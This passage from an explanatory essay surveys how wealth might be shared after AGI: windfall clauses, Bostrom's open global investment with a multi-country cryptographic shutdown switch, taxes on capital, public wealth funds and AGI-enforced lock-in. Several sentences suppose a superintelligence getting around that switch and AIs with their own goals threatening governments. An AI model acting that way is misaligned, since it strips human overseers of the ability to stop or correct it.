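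A company that signed the clause could avoid paying by spending all its income on more data centres, so that it never reported a profit. Competitors that had not signed could also grow faster. And a company that earned a twentieth of the world's output might be too powerful for a court to discipline, so the clause would be hardest to enforce when it was most needed. The clause would work best if governments were still more powerful than the company, in which case they could also tax the company.

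### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests spreading ownership before the profits arrive. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Even rival powers such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. Bostrom considers this close to present arrangements and intends it for the period before full superintelligence.

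The plan relies partly on self-interest. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation, and rival countries that expected some of the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project. The host government would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies or tax away their gains. The companies could keep some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise.

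Bostrom also suggests a remote switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval. No single country could stop the machines, but any six could by withholding approval until the host respected their rights.

Share ownership would be unequal, since people need money to buy shares. But Bostrom argues that an American government project would be more unequal globally, because it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Share ownership would still do little better for the world's poorest people, who have almost no money to buy shares. Bostrom hopes that charities and public funds would buy shares on their behalf.

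Control could remain much more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class for founders and other important parties carries 1,000. If the special class made up 1% of all shares, its holders would have 91% of the votes. He says the figures are only an example and that votes should ideally be widely distributed too. But founders rarely give up control voluntarily, and investors who want a share of the profits may accept an arrangement that leaves them no influence.

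Some critics doubt that investors would believe the promises. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* notes that China restricts foreign investment and closely controls its companies, and that even the United States may be unable to make credible commitments. Bostrom replies that this makes the plan less likely to happen, not less desirable. He also cites strong demand for American bonds as evidence that investors still trust the country. That demand is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the United States has never had to choose between repaying its bonds and controlling a superintelligence.

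Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward people for endangering humanity. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of extinction. Early investors have since made huge gains. Bostrom answers that societies do not usually confiscate wealth from people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still raise taxes on the largest gains. This is reasonable as a general principle, but Dai's complaint is also about the future, because more people will risk everyone's lives if they expect to keep whatever they earn by doing so.

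Another reader worried that the builders of a superintelligence could make it favour them over the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials misuse their positions too, and that under his plan both the company and the government could block a dangerous project. That would help as long as the two stayed independent. If they worked together, small shareholders would depend on the foreign governments that held keys, and a superintelligence might find a way around the switch.

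Governments could instead own an AGI project jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models such a project on Intelsat, an organisation through which member states built a global satellite network. The project would have a monopoly on AGI and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. But people's wealth would depend on what their own government did with its share of the proceeds, as it would under nationalisation.

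### When a state takes control

A government can control an AI company without buying it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The owners kept all their shares, but the company could not sell its best products for almost three weeks. Bostrom compares AI companies with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, which private investors own but the government tightly regulates. AI companies may be more tempting targets, because they could earn much larger profits while employing fewer voters.

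A government could also change whom the AI obeys. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the White House could ask companies to instruct their AIs to follow the US government, rather than the parent company, in cases of conflict. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but only as long as officials allowed it.

If the American government nationalised a company outright, the Constitution would require it to pay the owners just compensation, which courts usually take to mean the market price. O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. If the government bought the company at that price and its value then grew a hundredfold, the former shareholders would miss out on 99% of its final value. They might not feel robbed at first, since they could reinvest the money, but they could no longer invest in the company that turned out to matter most.

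Bostrom considers private property safer than international agreements. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but ended it by law in 1946. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld $100 million in compensation. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land.

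Bostrom finds fewer violations of ordinary property rights. In the Depression, the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this five to four. Many Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses during their wartime internment, and survivors received $20,000 each more than 40 years later. The government has also frozen or seized the assets of foreigners from hostile countries. Bostrom emphasises how unusual these cases were, but nearly all happened during a war or an economic crisis. The arrival of AGI might seem a similar emergency, so the low average rate of confiscation is only limited reassurance, especially for foreign shareholders.

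Russia after 1917 shows how much owners can lose when a regime changes. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry and the banks, abolished private ownership of land and refused to repay the tsar's debts. Wealthy Russians who fled kept little beyond what they could carry or already had abroad. French savers had lent the tsarist government large sums, and Russia did not agree to settle French claims until 1996, for $400 million, a small fraction of what they had lost. If new rulers governed the whole world after AGI, owners might not even be able to keep assets abroad.

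In China, some families recovered their position even though they had lost their property. The Communists took land from landlords and later, during the Cultural Revolution, closed schools and persecuted the old elite. In a 2020 paper, the economist Alberto Alesina and several colleagues reported that, among people born long afterwards, the elite's grandchildren earned about 16% more than others and had about 11% more years of schooling.

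These families had passed on skills and attitudes to work, and some had kept useful connections with relatives. After full automation, inherited skills would no longer help anyone earn a living, but connections could still help if the people who controlled the machines wanted to look after their relatives and friends.

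## Could voters still tax and share the wealth?

People who own no capital may still have a vote. Democracies already tax wages, profits and estates, and spend much of the money on people who own little. If they could still do this after full automation, a family without shares could live well even though nearly all income went to capital. But governments might care less about voters whose work they no longer needed.

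### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument of Rudolf Laine's essay. Over the past few centuries, governments came to treat ordinary people much better, partly because moral ideas changed and countries grew rich enough to pay for schools and hospitals. Governments also had selfish reasons, since a state that wanted to keep up with its rivals needed educated workers, prosperous customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders, so rulers had to take some notice of what they wanted.

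If AI replaced labour, governments would lose their selfish reasons for supporting their citizens. Revenue would come from data centres and robot factories, so money spent on educating a child would no longer come back in taxes, and strikes would no longer halt production. Governments could easily afford to support everyone, but they would do so only out of goodwill or because some institution forced them to.

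Competition between states could make them less willing to share wealth. Suppose two rival states own machines that return 20% a year. The first pays its citizens 30% of the returns, the second pays 5%, and both reinvest the rest. After 20 years the second has 2.4 times as much capital, which it could turn into weapons. The pressure is weaker if people want only comfort and payments can stay at the first year's amount. The second state would then end up with about a third more capital, and the first would by that time be spending only about 1% of its returns on its citizens. So competition makes it much harder to keep a promise of a fixed share of the economy than a promise of comfort.

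In an essay also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares such governments with rentier states, which live on a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Many of them have done little to improve ordinary people's lives. But political scientists disagree about how general this resource curse is, and it seems to depend on what a country was like before it became rich. Cabrales and Hauk found in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources* that greater resources go with less education and skill in countries with bad institutions, but with more in countries with good ones. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people have shared in the proceeds.

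That is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway's example doesn't show whether a state would look after people whose work and taxes it didn't need. People elsewhere have less reason for optimism. Rudolf's essay estimated that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, and voters in one country have no say over how another country taxes its machines.

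### Has anyone levelled wealth peacefully?

The historian Walter Scheidel, in *The Great Leveler* (2017), concluded that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate, peaceful reform. Drago and Laine use this to argue that voters are unlikely to equalise wealth after AI, especially while countries and companies compete for investors.

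Two of Scheidel's causes would also reduce inequality less than they used to. The Black Death reduced inequality by killing so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages, but a plague would not raise wages if nobody needed workers. The world wars destroyed much of what the rich owned, and governments found it easier to tax the rich heavily while they were conscripting millions of men. A war fought with drones would do the same damage, but there would be no conscripts to whom the state owed something in return.

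However, Scheidel's evidence is about reducing inequality that already exists. Voters who acted early would have the easier task of stopping it from growing. Most of the history he covers also predates mass electorates and income taxes, so it is weak evidence about what a determined electorate could do with an income tax.

### Would the rich keep paying?

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. The rich pay their taxes because the legal system, which is funded by other people's taxes, punishes those who cheat. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such an arrangement from lasting.

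The elderly are the largest group of recipients but the least useful comparison. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, the owners of the machines would not expect to become poor and need the payments they fund. Payments to people with lifelong disabilities are better evidence, but they are much smaller.

Redistribution should also do less economic harm than it does now. A surgeon who keeps only a fifth of her pay might perform fewer operations, but taxing a robot surgeon's owner wouldn't change how many operations the robot performs. Trammell and Patel add that voters consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less deserved than income from work, so they may be more willing to tax it. However, the tax might lead owners to build fewer robots, and in an economy that grows by adding machines, lower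 investment would slow growth more than it does today.

### Democracy as a commitment

Goldstein and Salib rely on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which explains why elites gave poorer people the vote. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and the poor receive 10 of them. In one year out of ten, the government is so weak that the poor could overthrow it. A revolution would permanently reduce output by 40 units a year, but the poor would get the remaining 60.

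In a dangerous year, the rich could offer the poor everything the country produces. The poor would still have reason to refuse, because they know the offer will lapse when the danger passes. If one year in ten is dangerous, and the poor receive 100 in those years and 10 in the others, they average 19 a year, far less than the 60 a year they could get by revolting. The rich would be willing to promise more for the safe years, but the poor would not believe them.

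Giving poor people the vote makes the promise to share wealth believable, because taking the vote back requires a coup or very broad consent. If voters then choose taxes that give the poor 65 units every year, the poor do better than they would by revolting, and the rich keep 35 instead of losing everything.

If revolt becomes impossible, the rich have no reason to offer anything, so a country without democracy will not get it this way. In a country that already has democracy, the rich would have to take the vote back, which in the example would gain them 55 units a year. They hold back today because a coup could cost them even more, since workers might strike and soldiers might refuse to fire. Machines would do neither, so in this model democracy might not last once people could no longer resist.

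Goldstein and Salib doubt that people will lose their political power. Like Trammell and Patel, they think that new weapons could give leaders more to fear from ordinary citizens. But Kulveit's objection applies here too, since a government that fears its people might control them instead of paying them. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that poor AIs with their own goals might threaten the government and demand redistribution, but rulers could buy off those AIs without giving people anything.

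A more promising argument that voters could still share the wealth does not depend on revolt. A leader who needs the support of five generals can give each a fifth of the budget, but one who needs 51 voters out of 100 can give each less than a fiftieth, so it is cheaper to win voters over with things that benefit everybody, such as clean air or medical research. This gives leaders a reason to serve even voters who do no work. The argument holds as long as a leader who loses an election has to leave office, which would depend on whether the machines in the army and police obeyed the law or the defeated leader.

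### Why machines are hard to tax

Even a secure democracy might struggle to tax capital, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all the returns from both countries into the other one. If the return is r, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after

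ln 1.5 / ln(1 + r) years.

That is over eight years at a return of 5%, a little over two years at 20% and seven months at 100%. Trammell and Patel use the 100% case to show that the high-tax country could have only half as much capital as its rival within a year, even if all its existing machines stayed where they were. The gap would open sooner if those machines wore out or became obsolete quickly.

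Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so owners could build them in a desert, at sea or eventually in space. Tax havens would also be harder to discipline. Today they have few people and therefore small economies, so larger countries can sanction them cheaply. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow those countries and threaten them instead. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would require an international agreement. They hope that AI could help governments detect cheating and credibly threaten to punish it.

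Even without an agreement, governments can partly remedy this by taxing owners on their wealth wherever it is, much as the United States taxes its citizens on income they earn abroad. To avoid the tax, an owner would have to emigrate, give up citizenship or hide the ownership, because moving a factory abroad would not reduce it. People are less willing to move themselves than their investments, but someone with a trillion dollars at stake might well move.

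### What could governments tax?

A tax on capital does the most to keep ownership widespread, especially if the rate rises with wealth. It also discourages saving. If machines return 20% and the government takes a quarter of that, a dollar saved this year buys $1.15 of goods next year instead of $1.20.

A flat tax on consumption avoids this problem. If people pay a 50% tax on whatever they spend, a dollar buys 67 cents' worth of goods now, or 80 cents' worth after a year invested at 20%. Waiting still gets them 20% more, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. But the tax takes little from owners who spend little. Somebody with $1 billion who earned 20% and spent $2 million a year would pay $1 million in tax, while the fortune grew by $197 million. Trammell and Patel point out that every dollar invested will eventually pay for somebody's consumption. Until then, though, the owner keeps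 control of the machines and might hold out for a government that lowers the tax.

Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living, because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. About half of what people leave behind is left unintentionally, because they died before they could spend it. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add public money to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. But this tax would collect very little if medicine let people live for centuries.

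Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. But a land tax cannot raise more than the land earns. If an acre rents for $100 a year, nobody will want to own it once the tax is $101. Natural resources receive about 5% of world income, so taxes on them can raise 5% at most. On a world output of $100 trillion, that is $625 a year for each of 8 billion people. If output grew 50-fold and the resource share stayed the same, it would be about $31,000 each, enough for a comfortable life even if governments taxed nothing else. The other 95% of income would still go to the owners of machines, so a land tax could end poverty while inequality kept growing. The tax would raise far more if land became the bottleneck on production, because land's share of income would rise.

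Governments could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth. American foundations already have to pay out a minimum share of their assets, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals. If the government confiscated any of the required amount that people failed to spend, the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a limit. It would keep the thriftiest families' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, although billionaires could comply by buying luxuries for themselves.

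### From charity to a kill switch

Once a government has raised the money, it has to decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho arrange the main options by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces the income.

Philanthropy gives citizens no influence over the machines. The owners might all pay because each wanted the others' cooperation, but they could renegotiate at any time, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on such an arrangement. A universal basic income, which Musk, Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed, gives citizens cash, but they influence the machines only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate the owners.

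A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. As a shareholder, the state can vote at company meetings and receives dividends wherever the company moves, so it avoids part of the problem of taxing capital that can leave the country. The state would still own no shares in a new company that started abroad.

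Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares. To stop the payments, a government would have to take property from millions of people, which would be more conspicuous than cutting a benefit. The danger is that people will sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them for very little to buyers who grew rich. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling the shares and on borrowing against a basic income.

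Their most extreme option is to give each citizen legal ownership of particular machines and a switch to shut them down or even destroy them. If a tenth of the population used their switches, a tenth of the machines would stop, as in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and that bad designs would be very dangerous. The scheme would also go out of date quickly. If the number of machines doubled every year and the new ones had no switches, citizens would control only 3% of them after five years.

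Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital directly, even though people could in principle use a basic income to buy shares. First, people used to living on wages may save too little. Second, widespread ownership makes it harder for a few people to dominate the country, which also protects those who own nothing. Third, one large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and can invest in private companies that would not deal with them. The second reason is the most important if the pessimists are right, because a cash income does not help people keep the power to demand more.

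### What governments and companies have proposed

No government has adopted a plan to share AI wealth on the scale that full automation would require. The closest thing in American law is Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years, each deposit would be worth about $3,400 at a 7% annual return or $26,600 at 20%.

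Anthropic (2026) wants to make these accounts permanent, extend them to all working-age adults in stages and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. In its June policy framework, it recommends starting while unemployment is still around 5%, because the accounts need time to grow. If unemployment rose above any historical peak, Anthropic lists a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible ways to raise money, and basic income and wealth funds as possible ways to share it. It notes that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue would fall behind as income shifted to owners. But Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports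 that he thought a basic income, paid for by AI companies or a higher capital gains tax, could become necessary.

In April, OpenAI published its own proposals, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, which include shifting taxes towards capital and creating a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but OpenAI left open who would finance it. Without a figure for the size of the fund, nobody can tell whether the payments would replace people's wages or only add a little to their income.

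The most ambitious proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. Large AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office promises everyone in America a first payment of over $1,000 from a 5% annual dividend. Young companies that reinvest all their income pay no dividends, so the commissioners might have to sell some of the shares or force those companies to pay dividends. The bill had not become law by August, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that companies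 or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. In February 2025 he ordered plans for a national wealth fund, and his administration has since taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a stake in OpenAI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion, and points out that the government would then profit from helping the company grow. That could make the government a less reliable regulator.

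The following table divides these stakes among 340 million Americans. It values OpenAI at $852 billion and assumes a fund pays out 5% a year.

| Public stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company (Axios' example) | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $125 | $6 |

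Even Sanders's fund would have to grow about 39-fold to pay everyone $40,000 a year. AI companies might grow that much if they automated the whole economy, but even then the smaller stakes would pay only a few hundred dollars. All three would pay only Americans. Britain launched a £500 million AI fund in 2026, equal to about £7 for each resident, but it is meant to support British start-ups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI.

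### What private wealth would mean

If everyone else lived on philanthropy, the owners of the machines would keep their fortunes and also decide whether other people could live well. Employers have never had quite that much power, because a worker can look for another job.

A basic income would make wealth less important for ordinary living. Somebody who received $40,000 a year from the state and had $200,000 invested at 5% would get only a fifth of their income from savings. They would need $800,000 of shares at the same rate to match the basic income. But they could not sell the basic income or leave it to their children, and a new parliament could abolish it. Large owners would pay more tax but still run their companies.

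A public wealth fund would reduce large owners' control over their companies more than their standard of living. Under Sanders's bill, a founder who owned 40% of a company would be left with 20%, and the fund would own 50%. The founder might still be a billionaire but could no longer overrule the fund's commissioners. Much of the power that came with the founder's shares would pass to the politicians who chose the commissioners.

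If every citizen had shares, wealth would become something people were born with, like citizenship. To keep it that way, the law would probably have to deny them an owner's usual right to sell, leaving them with the income and the shareholder vote. The rich could still hold far more, and taxes would have to limit how fast their holdings grew.

A citizen with a kill switch for their machines would not depend entirely on courts and police to protect their property. If the government turned against them, they could not force a machine to work for them, but they could stop it from working for anyone else.

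## Does wealth gain or lose its force if the future is locked in?

A later parliament could abolish a basic income, sell off a public wealth fund or cut the taxes that pay for both. It could also raise taxes on the rich or take their shares. AI might end this uncertainty by causing lock-in, a state in which nobody can change some institution, set of values or division of resources any longer. Lock-in could make present fortunes last as long as civilisation does, or it could leave the rich unable to change anything that matters to them.

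### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

No ruler or parliament has managed to fix the future for long. Founders die, their successors want other things, and judges reinterpret old laws. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these causes of change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) restates the argument using the example of a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever.

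The dominant power first trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution. It then puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. Because engineers can copy a digital mind exactly, the power stores copies in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. The AGIs that do the daily work keep learning, and their goals might drift, so the power sometimes reloads the original, which would never age, to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them questions.

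Perhaps few people would want to rebel, because the rulers could design new digital minds, and possibly even children, to approve of the regime. Two rival countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, if each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to verify their goals.

The rulers would not need all this technology at the start. They could secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they ran a 10% risk of losing power in every period, they would have about a 0.5% chance of still ruling after 50 periods. If the risk started at 10% and they halved it in each new period, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

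### Is lock-in likely?

The argument assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI a chosen goal, which they cannot yet do. It also assumes a dominant institution whose economic and military power nobody can contest. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create one, perhaps with a goal that partly satisfies each of them. Goldstein and Salib doubt this, because groups that disagree can already make deals through contracts and laws that last for different periods. They see no reason why those groups would choose a permanent deal instead.

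That is a strong reason to doubt that the world would agree to lock-in, but some country or company might impose it. MacAskill thinks that once AIs are improving AI, a small lead could quickly become decisive. Those in the lead would have a legitimate reason to build a surveillance system, since new weapons could kill millions of people, and they could later use it to stay in power. If they expected to live for thousands of years, they would also lose far more by giving up power. MacAskill considers lasting effects of this kind fairly likely this century. The historical record is weak evidence against him, because no earlier ruler had officials who couldn't be bribed and wouldn't die.

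Even without a dominant power, a division of resources could become permanent if defending resources were much easier than seizing them.

### Two opposite effects on wealth

Suppose a family faces a 1% risk each year of losing everything to war, revolution or confiscation. Its fortune has a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. An AGI that enforced property rights forever would remove this risk. Whatever each family owned when the AGI took charge would then be its starting share from then on.

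Even if the rules were permanent, people's shares of wealth could change. Families could squander their money or make bad investments, and the rules might require redistribution. MacAskill thinks the American founders' values could last extremely long if the United States builds superintelligence first and has AGIs enforce institutions based on those values. If the AGIs enforced today's Constitution as it stands, the government would always have to pay for property it took, but it could also always tax the owners.

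If the AGI enforced a plan for resources instead, wealth could lose most of its power. Suppose the plan reserves nine-tenths of all matter and energy for creating as many happy minds as possible, and lets people own and trade the rest. A trillionaire could live in luxury on part of the remaining tenth but could not redirect any of the reserved resources. Today someone that rich can pay lobbyists, fund a campaign or wait for a friendlier government. The AGI would have no use for a bribe and would never face an election, so anyone who wanted a different plan would need to buy or win influence before it took effect.

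Lawmakers could avoid both outcomes by giving important decisions an expiry date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to Madison, with a 19-year limit. The countries that created Intelsat began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date would make ownership more like a lease, because owners would be safe only until that date and would then depend on whoever voted on the renewal.

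### Who would own the stars?

Nearly all the resources anyone could ever own are in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured most of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Other stars offer vastly more. According to MacAskill, a few hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each probe could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industry when they arrived.

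If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Even if they sold or gave some away, later holdings would still depend heavily on the first division. Current law does little to settle that division. MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources the Outer Space Treaty forbids, that the United States is very permissive about them, and that the Artemis Accords, a set of international agreements on space, are not binding.

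He therefore thinks it reasonably likely that whoever seizes resources first will keep them. Under that rule, having the best rockets and AI at the time of settlement would matter most, and money would help mainly by paying for them. An auction would instead reward wealth directly. If American households bid for stars in proportion to their present wealth, an average household in the richest 1% would get about 700 times as many as an average household in the poorest half.

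If the stars were divided equally, present wealth would not matter. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so each of 8.2 billion people could have about twelve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) warns that if people had little opportunity to trade, many stars would go to owners who had no use for them or who used them to do harm. Free trade would help with the first problem, but some people might sell their stars for very little, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. Somebody would also have to decide whether digital people and future generations should get shares.

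Humanity could instead own the stars in common and decide together how to use them. Goldstein and Salib object that people have little reason to develop a resource when everyone else can take the results. They also think that if individual holdings were very small, one owner holding out for more money could stop a project that needed a thousand owners' consent. They prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if the first to arrive get them. Trade would then move each resource to whoever could use it best, and owners who hoarded a resource would risk somebody inventing a substitute.

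This may be right about how well people would use the stars, but it does little for those who got none. A company that claimed a thousand stars and sold 900 of them would still have whatever the buyers paid. Inventors have found substitutes for many materials, but nobody can do without matter and energy.

People could also decide some of the shares before anyone reaches the stars. *World funds*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, proposes that any company working on general AI should set aside perhaps 1% of its stock for all living people to own equally. Like the Windfall Clause, the promise would be easy to make but hard to enforce, because it would take effect only once the company was worth "a trillion dollars or some absurd number". If the company was worth $1 trillion, 1% would come to about $1.20 per person, but if it owned the Milky Way, the same stake would come to one star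 for every eight people.

MacAskill would rather delay dividing up space. He suggests, for example, that new space laws could require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. Temporary ownership would work badly at these distances, since a 20-year right to a star 50 light years away would expire before any probe could reach it.

### Owners with nothing to trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* why the first division might be final even if owners were free to trade. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, of which Ada owns 70 and Ben owns 30. Ada wants to build as many shrines to herself as possible, and Ben wants as many happy copies of himself as possible. Like the two AIs that each wanted as much matter as possible, they value each additional unit as much as the last and do not mind waiting. Neither cares about the other's project.

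Suppose Ada owns 70 galaxies and Ben owns 30, and each galaxy is worth one unit to whoever owns it. Any exchange that gives Ada five more units takes five from Ben, and she has nothing else to offer him.

This result depends on Ada and Ben's unusual wishes. If Ben wanted only to live in the Milky Way, he would give Ada all his other galaxies for whatever part of it she owned. He might also trade for a safer galaxy or an earlier delivery. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore call gains from trade "especially unlikely" in cases like theirs, not impossible. Owners might also find one use that satisfies both. Someone who wants blissful minds and someone who wants wise ones could fill their galaxies with minds that are both, but worshippers of rival gods would have more trouble finding a shared use.

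Few people today want an unlimited number of galaxies, but very rich people might run out of other things to want. Once they had every comfort, they would spend most of their remaining wealth on whatever they never tired of. That could be charity, but billionaires now give away only about $50 billion a year, while their $16 trillion in wealth could earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return.

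Ownership could also change through threats. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a group could commit to making things that others regard as bad unless they hand over resources. If Ben hated cruelty to animals, Ada could threaten to breed animals and torture them unless he gave her a galaxy. The first division of resources would be final only if something prevented such extortion.

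### What invention could change

Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument treats the value of the stock as fixed. Owners can gain by dividing up research, like the two AIs that specialised in rockets and computers, and by selling each other new ways to use what they have. For example, if Ben discovers how to get 20% more out of any galaxy, he can sell that discovery to other owners.

| | Ada's galaxies | Value to Ada | Ben's galaxies | Value to Ben |
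|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben keeps it secret | 70 | 70 | 30 | 36 |
| Ben sells it for 7 galaxies | 63 | 75.6 | 37 | 44.4 |

Both sides gain from the sale, even though they are as greedy and patient as before. The first division can therefore still change as long as there is something left to invent.

The change would probably be limited. Ada would trade at most 11 galaxies for this discovery, and fewer if her own AIs could soon make it. She also has more than twice as many computers for research as Ben, so over time she might sell him more discoveries than she bought, and her share would grow. Someone with no galaxies would have no computers and probably nothing to sell. This trade would stop if inventions ran out, but Goldstein and Salib cite the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that they might not, since discovering a field's basic laws can start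 invention in that field rather than end it.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a different kind of deal, using the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as one full of flourishing strangers. If they all agree to create flourishing strangers, each gets a million galaxies they value a thousandth as much, instead of one galaxy of copies. By each person's own standards, that is a thousand times better.

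The same deal would fail with Ada and Ben, because two galaxies of strangers would be worth only a five-hundredth as much to each of them as one galaxy full of copies. The deal needs more than a thousand owners with equal holdings, so it wouldn't work if the first division gave almost everything to a few people. It would also be hard to enforce, since each owner would prefer that everyone else switched while they didn't. If the permanent rules allowed it, a government could solve this by taxing all the owners, which would change what the galaxies were used for even if nobody's share of them changed.

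### Patient and impatient owners

Owners who care less about the distant future can still trade with those who value it as much as the present. Suppose Ada and Ben start with 50 galaxies each, but Ben is now impatient. Every century he willingly sells Ada a tenth of his remaining galaxies for energy he can enjoy right away, and she willingly buys them. He has about 17 galaxies left after a thousand years and a quarter of one after five thousand. Like the thriftier of the two families, Ada eventually owns nearly everything because she is more patient.

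If many owners traded like this, the impatient ones would sell out first, and the galaxies would end up with patient people who wanted as many as possible. These people would have little reason to trade with one another. The final division would depend on how patient people were as well as on who owned what at the start.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that patient owners need time to increase their share of wealth. They wouldn't have that time if people made the most important decisions soon after AGI and those decisions lasted. Somebody who happened to be rich when the decisions were made could have more say over the distant future than somebody who would have saved for it for a thousand years.

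## What could great wealth still buy, and is it worth saving for?

People deciding how much to put into a pension want to know whether the money they give up now will get them anything they care about later. Even if their holdings survive AGI, the answer depends on what they want, because some wants can be satisfied with few resources, while more resources would always help satisfy others.

### What more wealth could buy

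In his exchange with Rudolf and Rudolf's readers, Kokotajlo guessed that people would be able to buy a planet after AGI for the price of a house today. He argued to one reader that saving half of your income now makes a clear difference to your life, because you have to live in a cheap flat instead of a nice house, while owning a whole planet with superintelligent servants would let you do hardly anything more than owning half of one. If he is right, people who save for such a world would noticeably lower their standard of living now for a later gain they wouldn't notice.

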